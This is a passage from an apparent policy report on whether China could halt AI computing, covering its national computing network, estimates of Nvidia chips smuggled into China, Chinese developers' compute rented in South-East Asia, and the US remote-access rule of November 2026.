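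The action plan aimed to connect the public computing of leading companies by 2026 and to largely complete standard connections for public computing nationwide by 2028. "Public" here appears to mean capacity offered to outside users, so a developer's private training cluster could stay outside the network even if MIIT fully met its targets.

Shanghai's notice to suppliers offers introductions to customers and possible funding in return for joining. Applicants must have a good credit record and normally commit for at least a year. The companies regulators would most want to watch are therefore among the least likely to join.

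Mixed chips are a serious obstacle to pooling computing power. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software need changes before they can run on Huawei's chips, which use CANN instead. According to Tom's Hardware, the two therefore can't be merged into one seamless cloud, so MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware. In April 2026 CAICT still listed mixed hardware and network bottlenecks among the main constraints on the industry.

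Long-distance delays are a smaller problem for many jobs. China Mobile has cut the delay between Wuhan and the eight hubs to 10 milliseconds, half the government's 2025 maximum. A customer who wants to train a model can also wait for a free cluster. Splitting one training run between distant sites is much harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly.

Companies also disagree about who should do the scheduling. Fang Lei, a computing executive, told China Securities Journal that customers should themselves combine capacity from different suppliers, because they care most about cost. The NDRC has said that market forces will play the decisive role in the network. In October 2026 People's Daily was still reporting that multiple constraints held back the allocation of computing across regions.

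These obstacles matter much less for a halt than for trade in computing. Officials can count Huawei and Nvidia clusters on the same list and shut down either kind by cutting its power.

### Selling computing and stopping it

MIIT's platform is largely a marketplace. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and about 2,000 products. MIIT also wants to develop "computing power supermarkets" and "computing power banks", according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Removing a supplier from such a marketplace would block new orders, but jobs already running would continue because they run under the supplier's own software.

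A scheduling platform has more control because it chooses where new jobs go. According to CCPIT, the National Data Administration's platform could schedule only 110 exaflops. That is about 111,000 H100e, or 7% of the official total for the end of 2025. Even on those machines, permission to place a job may not include permission to cancel someone else's. To cancel other users' jobs, the platform would need administrator rights on the cluster, which the owner could withdraw.

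MIIT designed the network to keep computing available. Its action plan calls for backup systems, emergency plans and drills to keep supply stable, and for rules on how members leave. The plan for the nodes describes six core systems for tasks such as registration, trading, monitoring and security, but does not describe any of them as a way to stop jobs on a supplier's machines.

Beijing could add remote shutdown to the platforms by making it a condition of joining. The state carriers could probably introduce it first, because they own both clusters and scheduling software. Private developers would have good reason to resist, since a fault or a hacker could then stop their work too. Until remote shutdown exists, the platforms would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, such as to a site that reports idle chips while drawing its usual amount of power.

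## Smuggled and unregistered chips inside China

Chinese officials may know where many of the country's smuggled chips are, although these chips seem the most obvious gap in Beijing's lists. Dealers have brought hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips into China in violation of US law, and many of the buyers want to keep their purchases secret, mainly from the US government.

### Smuggled, undeclared and unregistered

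A smuggled chip is one brought into China in breach of US export controls, and an unregistered chip is one that appears in no record held by central regulators. Many chips fit only one of these definitions, because Chinese regulators don't compile their records to enforce US law. A smuggler may or may not also have broken China's own customs rules on declaring goods and paying duty.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes in its estimate of the trade, *Diversion and resale* (2026), that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), for which GamersNexus' hardware reviewers interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops, describes the Chinese end of the trade as simply a market. A company that bought smuggled chips therefore has no general reason to hide them from the Chinese police.

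Smugglers who broke US law did not always need to deceive Chinese customs. According to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, officers had done little to stop chip imports before autumn 2025 as long as the importer paid the duty. Travellers with a few chips in their luggage probably didn't declare them. Semafor describes a Chinese student who earned $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs.

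People also smuggle goods that Washington doesn't restrict. In July 2026 Hong Kong officers found about 225,000 undeclared chips in a private car on its way to the mainland, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026). The chips were worth about $3.50 each, so they were almost certainly ordinary components. Prosecutors charged the two men in the car over the missing paperwork.

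Other shipments have false paperwork. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers in transit between two other Asian countries that were declared as electric components. If an importer repeated that description at the Chinese border, Beijing's customs record of the shipment would not show that it contained AI chips.

| Example | Broke US export law? | Evaded Chinese customs? | Missing from central records? |
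|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer declares a banned server at the border and sells it to a university by public tender | Yes | No | No |
| A traveller carries six banned chips into China and sells them to a start-up | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| A company with a US licence moves its H200s from Hong Kong without Beijing's approval | Probably not | Yes | Partly: officials know the buyer |
| A company sells lawfully bought chips, which then change hands twice more | No | No | Probably |

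A halt order would have trouble only with chips in the last column. Estimates of smuggling measure the first.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

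The researchers estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the foreign end, they listed cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, drawing on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and excluding attempts that had clearly failed. The listed cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The researchers reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The result was about 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

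At the Chinese end, Epoch AI estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips and how many each sold. Newspaper reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year, and for most of the period it assumed that a dealer sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such dealers and that companies arranged the rest themselves. For example, if 75 dealers sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000 a year, and the whole trade would be about 183,000 (150,000 ÷ 0.82). The method gave about 700,000 H100 equivalents over the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million, when Epoch AI used the full ranges and assumed higher sales during a US ban on the H20 in mid-2025.

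The two results can't be added, because a chip that leaves a warehouse in Malaysia and turns up in Shenzhen would appear in both. Epoch AI instead averaged them, giving more weight to the first. The combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to the second, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median. The headline number therefore depends partly on how the methods were combined.

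### How the detection rate changes the total

The largest uncertainty is how much of the smuggling investigators and journalists have missed. Epoch AI assumes they detected about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same study gives the upper end as 60%. Epoch AI based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

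Dividing the known cases by the detection rate gives a rough total. If all 282,000 H100e in the known cases had reached China and investigators had detected 10% of the trade, the total would be 282,000 ÷ 0.10 = 2.8 million H100e. At a detection rate of 80%, it would be about 350,000.

Those totals are too high, because not every chip on the list reached China. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of those ranges are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. The smaller cases add 30,000, and Epoch AI's further 20% discount for unreliable reports brings the total down to about 150,000.

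| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 H100e arrived | Total if about 150,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's result for this method, so the simple division reproduces most of what the simulation does. Moving the detection rate from 10% to 80% changes the total eightfold, and no direct evidence shows which rate is right.

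Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that the undetected trade resembles the detected trade. A $2.5 billion scheme leaves invoices, shipping records and disgruntled employees, and seems much more likely to be discovered than a few servers in a lorry. If investigators have already found most of the biggest schemes, the true total is nearer the bottom of the range, and a larger share of the undetected chips arrived in small shipments.

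### Other estimates

The main earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. In April 2025, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria used their figure to project smuggling for that year. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to the same unit.

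| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total to end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000, including CNAS's 2024 estimate |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The annual figures don't add up exactly to the totals because they are medians of separate distributions.

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. Press reports and the Supermicro indictment describe large Blackwell shipments, so Epoch AI is probably right to assume a more powerful mix.

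The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its model of dealers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk took its starting point from CNAS too. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips is the main new evidence, and it depends heavily on two cases that no court has yet decided.

These figures also all stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude chips smuggled in since then and include any that have since broken or left the country.

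### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Epoch AI puts the servers at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment traces $510 million worth of them to China over two months in 2025. It alleges that the South-East Asian company couldn't have stored or used what it was ordering, and that most of its servers went on to China through brokers.

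Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e. They may not all be in China, since some could be in storage, in transit or sold elsewhere. But *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation whose sources said that many of the chips a Megaspeed affiliate imported had gone to China. US officials had also found powerful chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024.

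Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both cases provide much more information about middlemen than about final users, but the Financial Times investigation identified a Shanghai subsidiary of Century Huatong, a Chinese games company, as one of the main distributors inside China. If that is right, a substantial part of the trade went through a company that Chinese officials could visit the same day to request its customer list. Bulk shipments may make a halt order easier to enforce, because the records of a few wholesalers would cover many chips.

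### Large buyers, universities and small holders

Some smuggled chips appear to have gone to companies that Beijing already knows well. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) mentions a separate allegation that DeepSeek trained models on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. Neither allegation is proven, but a cluster of thousands of chips would need a large power connection, and DeepSeek is one of the companies whose H200 purchases officials were approving in July 2026.

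Companies outside the AI industry have also bought chips in bulk. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips that a broker arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. The chips would draw nearly five megawatts, more than twice Shanghai's threshold for energy checks.

Public institutions buy far fewer chips but leave better records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Suppliers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sales went through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.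 *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the buyers were on US blacklists.

Chinese institutions have been buying banned Nvidia chips for several years. The Star's *China's military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024), a Reuters investigation of tender documents, found that military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought small batches from largely unknown suppliers during the previous year.

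Beijing could find all 56 of these chips, because the evidence comes from its own procurement records. It could also reach the buyers through the ministries that run them and the Party committees inside them. But 56 chips are only about one in 8,000 of Epoch AI's total, so they are almost no guide to where the rest are. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is around the price of one server. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named.

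Publicity may make these records less useful. After foreign researchers find a university's chip purchases in a public tender, the university has good reason to leave the chip model out of its next tender. This would hide the purchase from Washington, but it would also remove the chip from one of the few records Beijing keeps of individual purchases.

Start-ups, small laboratories, repair shops and cloud resellers are the hardest to trace. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Semafor, the quantities of chips on sale in 2024 suited a start-up or small research institute but were too small for a technology giant. A seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A cluster of 300 chips would draw about 0.6 megawatts, well below Shanghai's threshold, and an owner who used it only for research might not need a telecoms licence.

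### Chinese customs turns against Nvidia chips

The customs checks of autumn 2025 first targeted the H20 and the RTX 6000D. The CAC reportedly coordinated the teams that inspected data-centre hardware at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. The Financial Times reported that officers later extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch chips smuggled in violation of US law. Its report relied on unnamed sources, and Chinese customs did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*.

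Beijing's checks were meant to promote Chinese chips, not to help Washington, but they probably changed how smugglers deal with Chinese officials. Importers lost little by declaring a banned server and paying the duty before October 2025, but after that they could lose the server if they declared it. Dealers who carried on had a strong new reason to mislabel goods or avoid the checkpoint, so chips that arrived in 2026 are more likely to be missing from Chinese records than those that arrived in 2024.

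Most of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's figure probably arrived before this change. If smugglers brought in the 2025 chips at an even rate, about four-fifths of the total arrived before October. Customs officers may therefore have seen and taxed much of the stock. However, customs records name the importer and don't show where the chips went next.

Beijing also has to guard against smuggling of the H200s held in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives a total of 600,000. Even if that figure is too high, the stockpile could be comparable to all the computing power that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Companies tired of waiting for permits might try to move some of the chips across the border secretly.

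### The black market in late 2026

Rising prices suggest that the two governments' efforts have made smuggled chips scarcer. Chinese dealers told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the price of a DGX B300, Nvidia's flagship eight-chip server, had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that even servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were using gaming cards instead.

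Demand for AI computing in China was certainly growing fast, which could explain some of the price increase. But buyers would hardly pay three times as much for obsolete servers if newer ones were easy to get, so enforcement probably reduced supply too. It is much harder to separate the effect of Chinese customs from that of US prosecutions. By November a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A rack can hold several servers, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the June price.

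The supply of smuggled chips may be about to increase. After the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, sellers began offering thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, adds that Asian data centres were looking for US tenants and that rental prices had dipped. Because chips are cheaper outside China and still very expensive inside it, smugglers can earn more on each one. The rule could therefore lead Chinese companies to replace some of the computing they rented abroad with unregistered chips at home.

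Some chips also leave China. A trader in Shenzhen's grey market, where B300 servers were still on sale, said Russians and Iranians bought Nvidia chips there too. Counts of chips entering the country therefore overstate how many remain, though probably not by much.

### How many smuggled chips are unregistered?

No source measures what share of the smuggled chips the Chinese government has on record. Epoch AI estimates how many chips entered China, and C4ADS lists a few that appear in public records, but neither compares the smuggled stock with the records of MIIT, the NDRC or Chinese customs.

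A rough range is still possible, but it depends on how many smuggled chips are at large sites and how often large and small sites are missing from the records. The percentages below are guesses, applied to Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e. Large sites have about a thousand chips or more, and small sites include public institutions.

| Scenario | Smuggled chips at large sites | Unregistered at large sites | Unregistered at small sites | Unregistered overall | H100e |
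|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large buyers, good records | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% | 170,000 |
| Even split | 50% | 20% | 65% | 43% | 280,000 |
| Mostly small buyers, poor records | 30% | 30% | 80% | 65% | 430,000 |

In the even split, for instance, the overall share is 0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 65% = 42.5%.

On these assumptions, between a quarter and two-thirds of smuggled chips are unregistered. Because the total number smuggled is also uncertain, the unregistered stock could be anywhere from about 75,000 H100e (a quarter of Epoch AI's lower bound) to over a million (two-thirds of its upper bound).

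The lower half of the range of shares seems more likely for chips that arrived before October 2025. The multibillion-dollar schemes suggest that much of the trade was in bulk, customs officers were letting declared chips in, and owners had little to fear from Beijing. The upper half is more plausible for chips that arrived later. State-funded data centres also face the ban on foreign chips, so operators that kept their Nvidia servers in them now have a reason to hide them from Beijing as well as Washington.

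### Finding them through the dealers

Unregistered chips may still be traceable. Dealers have to advertise, and Wall Street Journal reporters contacted 25 of them in 2024. Chinese police could find at least as many, and they could demand payment records and chat histories. If about a hundred dealers handle four-fifths of the trade, as Epoch AI's model implies, police could find small owners much faster through those dealers' records than by searching every office building in Shenzhen.

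Repair shops could provide further leads. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, so their owners depend on the independent shops that GamersNexus visited, where technicians salvage parts from broken boards. The owner of a large smuggled cluster would need repairs fairly often.

Such tracing would take days or weeks, however, and would work best if Beijing did it before an emergency. Dealers have little reason to destroy their customer lists now, but once a halt was in force and working chips were worth far more, both dealers and customers would benefit from destroying the records. Some chips will also have been resold, and the roughly one-fifth that companies imported for themselves would not appear in any dealer's accounts.

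Beijing could instead ask owners to come forward. Owning the chips is not in itself a crime, so a registration scheme that promised not to confiscate them might attract many owners. Confiscation would also be a stronger threat than the written fines, because a single B300 server costs over 8 million yuan. But owners would have to trust the promise while Beijing was discouraging the use of foreign chips. They would also worry that a national list might leak to US investigators, who could use it to find the owners' suppliers.

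### Lawful chips that nobody has recorded

Chips can drop out of the records without any smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, China had lawfully imported or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100e. That includes $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, which Chinese companies bought before Washington restricted them. Most of these chips probably went to large companies, but owners resell older chips as they upgrade.

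If only one lawful chip in twenty had disappeared from the records this way, the unregistered stock would be about 60,000 H100e larger. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090D V2 are even harder to count, because shops sold them openly for ordinary computers and a buyer could put eight in a server without telling anyone. A search only for smuggled chips would miss both the lawful chips missing from the records and the gaming cards.

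## Chinese developers' rented computing in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere

Chinese police can't switch off offshore compute, the chips outside mainland China that Chinese developers own or rent and use over a network, as they could a smuggled server traced to an office in Shenzhen. Offshore chips may be easier to find than smuggled ones, because the largest known clusters are in commercial data centres in South-East Asia. But the buildings, and usually the chips, belong to companies that don't answer to Beijing.

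### Why Chinese developers rent

Chinese developers rent chips abroad mainly because US law long treated renting more leniently than buying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could use chips somebody else owned. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this freedom to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, which concluded that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network.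 BIS confirmed that position in 2014 and kept to it until November 2026.

Some Chinese companies may also own chips abroad. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' foreign offices. BIS closed it on 31 May 2026 by stating that the 2023 licence requirement still applied. It is unclear how many chips had been sold this way by then, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using or servicing them.

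It can also be unclear whether a Chinese company is an owner or a tenant. The Straits Times has reported a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips, and the money allegedly went toward Nvidia servers. The distinction would matter in a halt, because Beijing can tell a Chinese owner to switch machines off for good, whereas a tenant can only stop using them.

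### From the building to the training run

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants several thousand chips for three years. A landlord in Johor has built a data hall and contracted for electricity. A cloud company registered in Singapore buys the servers and leases space in the hall. The developer's Singapore subsidiary then rents the cluster from the cloud company. Technicians on site replace failed parts and keep the cooling running, while the developer's engineers decide what the chips compute.

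Those engineers can stay in Hangzhou. They log in over an encrypted connection, submit a job to the cluster's scheduling software and watch its progress much as they would with a cluster in China. Sending the training data is harder, because 100 terabytes would take more than nine days at a steady one gigabit per second. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had instead flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

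The finished model is much smaller than the data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would take a little over two hours to send over the same connection. A developer that sends its data by air therefore needs the connection to China only to send instructions and to transfer the finished model at the end.

Several parties could stop the work:

| Party | How it can stop the work | What limits it |
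|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | Disconnect the site | Other tenants lose power too, and backup generators may start |
| Landlord | Cut power to one hall and lock the doors | It may not know what the tenant's chips are doing |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | Suspend the customer, shut down the servers or remove them | It loses rent and may face a lawsuit |
| On-site technicians | Switch off machines or unplug the network | They normally act on their employer's instructions |
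| Developer in China | End its jobs and delete its files remotely | It cannot stop the owner from renting the chips to someone else |

The cloud company's ability to stop individual jobs depends on what it rents out. A customer that rents whole servers usually gets administrator rights, so the company may not see individual jobs, although it can still shut down the machines. If the customer works through the company's own platform, the company can cancel a single training run and leave everything else running.

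Only the developer is within Beijing's jurisdiction. A foreign cloud company that cut off a paying customer at a Chinese ministry's request would be breaking its contract. If the customer itself asked for the shutdown and kept paying, the company would have no commercial reason to refuse.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and their suppliers

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025, according to the Financial Times. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, names Tencent as another Chinese company that such centres could lawfully serve. She also says Megaspeed has built data centres throughout the region.

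The largest single case with a published number is ByteDance's reported access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At Epoch AI's rate of roughly 2.5 H100e per B200, that is about 90,000 H100e, or one-seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An order from Beijing that covered every computer in China but not these chips would still leave ByteDance with enough for a very large training run.

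A data-centre landlord and its tenant may depend equally on each other. DayOne, a data-centre company that grew out of the international business of GDS, relies heavily on one customer. If such a customer asked its landlord to shut down the halls it rents but kept paying, the landlord would almost certainly agree. If the customer stopped paying, the landlord would need a new tenant as soon as possible, and the chips' owner would be looking for one too.

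Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, so Washington itself lacked a full picture of these rentals. The practice had drawn attention when the Beijing developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and the review followed.

Even a cluster of national importance to China is hard to pick out from Malaysia's official electricity totals. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would need only about 75 megawatts with cooling, or about 0.3% of that.

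Those totals also include a lot of unused power. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They wanted to lock in the price, and they expected their profits to outweigh any penalty for leaving the power unused.

### What Chinese developers say they would lose

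People in the industry describe offshore chips as important to China's best models, though few will say so under their own names. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips.

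That expectation gives a crude measure of how much Moonshot depends on computing abroad. If the time between releases depended only on the amount of computing, a doubling of that time would mean that half of Moonshot's computing was abroad. The true share could well be different, because release dates also depend on ideas and staff, and chips abroad may be more useful for training than the same number of H100e at home, where the hardware is often a mixture of types. Companies affected by US restrictions may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the harm. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a halt confined to the mainland would slow a developer like Moonshot without stopping it.

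Practitioners in Malaysia sounded pessimistic about the business for other reasons. The Shanghai source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". A project manager who had left a China-linked computing company in Johor in October said he was glad he left before the news broke. These remarks concern clusters that companies had yet to build, and give little indication of how much existing computing would disappear.

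### The US rule of 19 November

A US rule ended most of Chinese developers' freedom to rent computing abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located, and it covers indirect access through a middleman as well as direct access.

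According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers advanced AI chips, computers and servers built around them, and the associated software and technology, but not memory chips on their own. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building a few US chips into a larger machine.

The threshold for a "significant" volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

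1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A supplier would reach the limit with about 300 B200s. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia is about 120 times that size. The limit is also somewhat below the size at which Shanghai routinely inspects a computing site's energy use, so the US government is now asking about clusters in Johor that would be too small for those inspections.

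Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. The rule also covers changes of use, so if a data centre bought its chips for Malaysian banks and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, whoever made the change would need a licence.

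A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Garekar expects this to create a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and an easier path for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore would apparently still need a licence to give ByteDance more than the threshold amount of computing.

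BIS left out commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The exception is valuable to ByteDance, whose main business runs on such systems. It will also be hard to police, since a company could relabel a training run as recommendation work.

### Clusters that were already running

The rule requires data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies to get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". It does not require existing clusters to be switched off. BIS will decide applications case by case, so some of these rentals may continue with its approval.

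An operator that neither applied nor cut off its Chinese customers would therefore keep its chips but might find it hard to buy more. That threat is severe for a company that plans to expand, but much weaker for one that has finished building and means to run its existing chips until they wear out, though it too will eventually want spare parts.

Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier deployments as "contestable" and advises companies, which can comment until 19 January, to consider objecting. Wiley points out that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not abandoned it. The new control still applies to the movement or use of hardware, and the US has no general ban on letting a Chinese customer log in.

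Congress may extend export controls to cover remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a bill that would do this and has passed the House of Representatives. If it became law, Washington would have a more direct basis for telling a cloud company to close an account. Under the present rule, Washington has to rely on the company's need for more American chips.

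Suppliers have added their own restrictions. Nvidia has reportedly set a 51% non-Chinese requirement for overseas clouds. If the requirement applies to capacity, a cloud with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese developers. If it applies to ownership, it would exclude Chinese-controlled clouds, but a Malaysian owner could still serve only Chinese customers, within the limits of the US rule. Some sellers have reportedly refused to supply data centres of this kind. Nvidia's pause in shipping licensed H200s also affects computing abroad, because the US licences required buyers to keep most of those chips outside the mainland.

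### Malaysia's and Singapore's responses

Malaysia publicly sided with Washington on 18 November, a day before the US rule took effect, when the government said that data centres had to comply with it (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

On 24 November, Washington put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Within about a day, Malaysia's trade ministry had told the country's investment agency to notify data-centre operators that they should not host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. This is the clearest example so far of a host government trying to cut named companies off from computing, and Malaysia acted faster than Sichuan had against its cryptocurrency miners.

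It was also much easier than a halt. The ministry had seven names that another government had already published, and Mustaffa describes a notice to operators but does not mention inspections or disconnected power. The ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law, but advice to avoid a blacklisted company may not create a new legal duty. Malaysia seems to have noticed this gap, because on 12 November, before the US rule appeared, it said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026).

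Malaysia has financial reasons to keep both the United States and China content. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore each contributed around 38 billion. A Malaysian minister would be reluctant to refuse an urgent Chinese request, but would probably want to know that Washington did not object before sending anyone to turn off American chips.

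Singapore has been more guarded. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how local companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws. Under the US rule, Singapore's data centres will have to check who ultimately owns their customers, so that a shell company can't hide a Chinese parent.

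Governments can be slow to act on each other's requests, as Singapore's experience with the United States suggests. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations into chip purchases despite repeated requests, according to Garekar. The case involved possible false declarations over Supermicro servers, and both countries had an interest in solving it. A Chinese request to shut down a foreign-owned cluster overnight would start with less goodwill and no established procedure.

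### Who would act if Beijing asked

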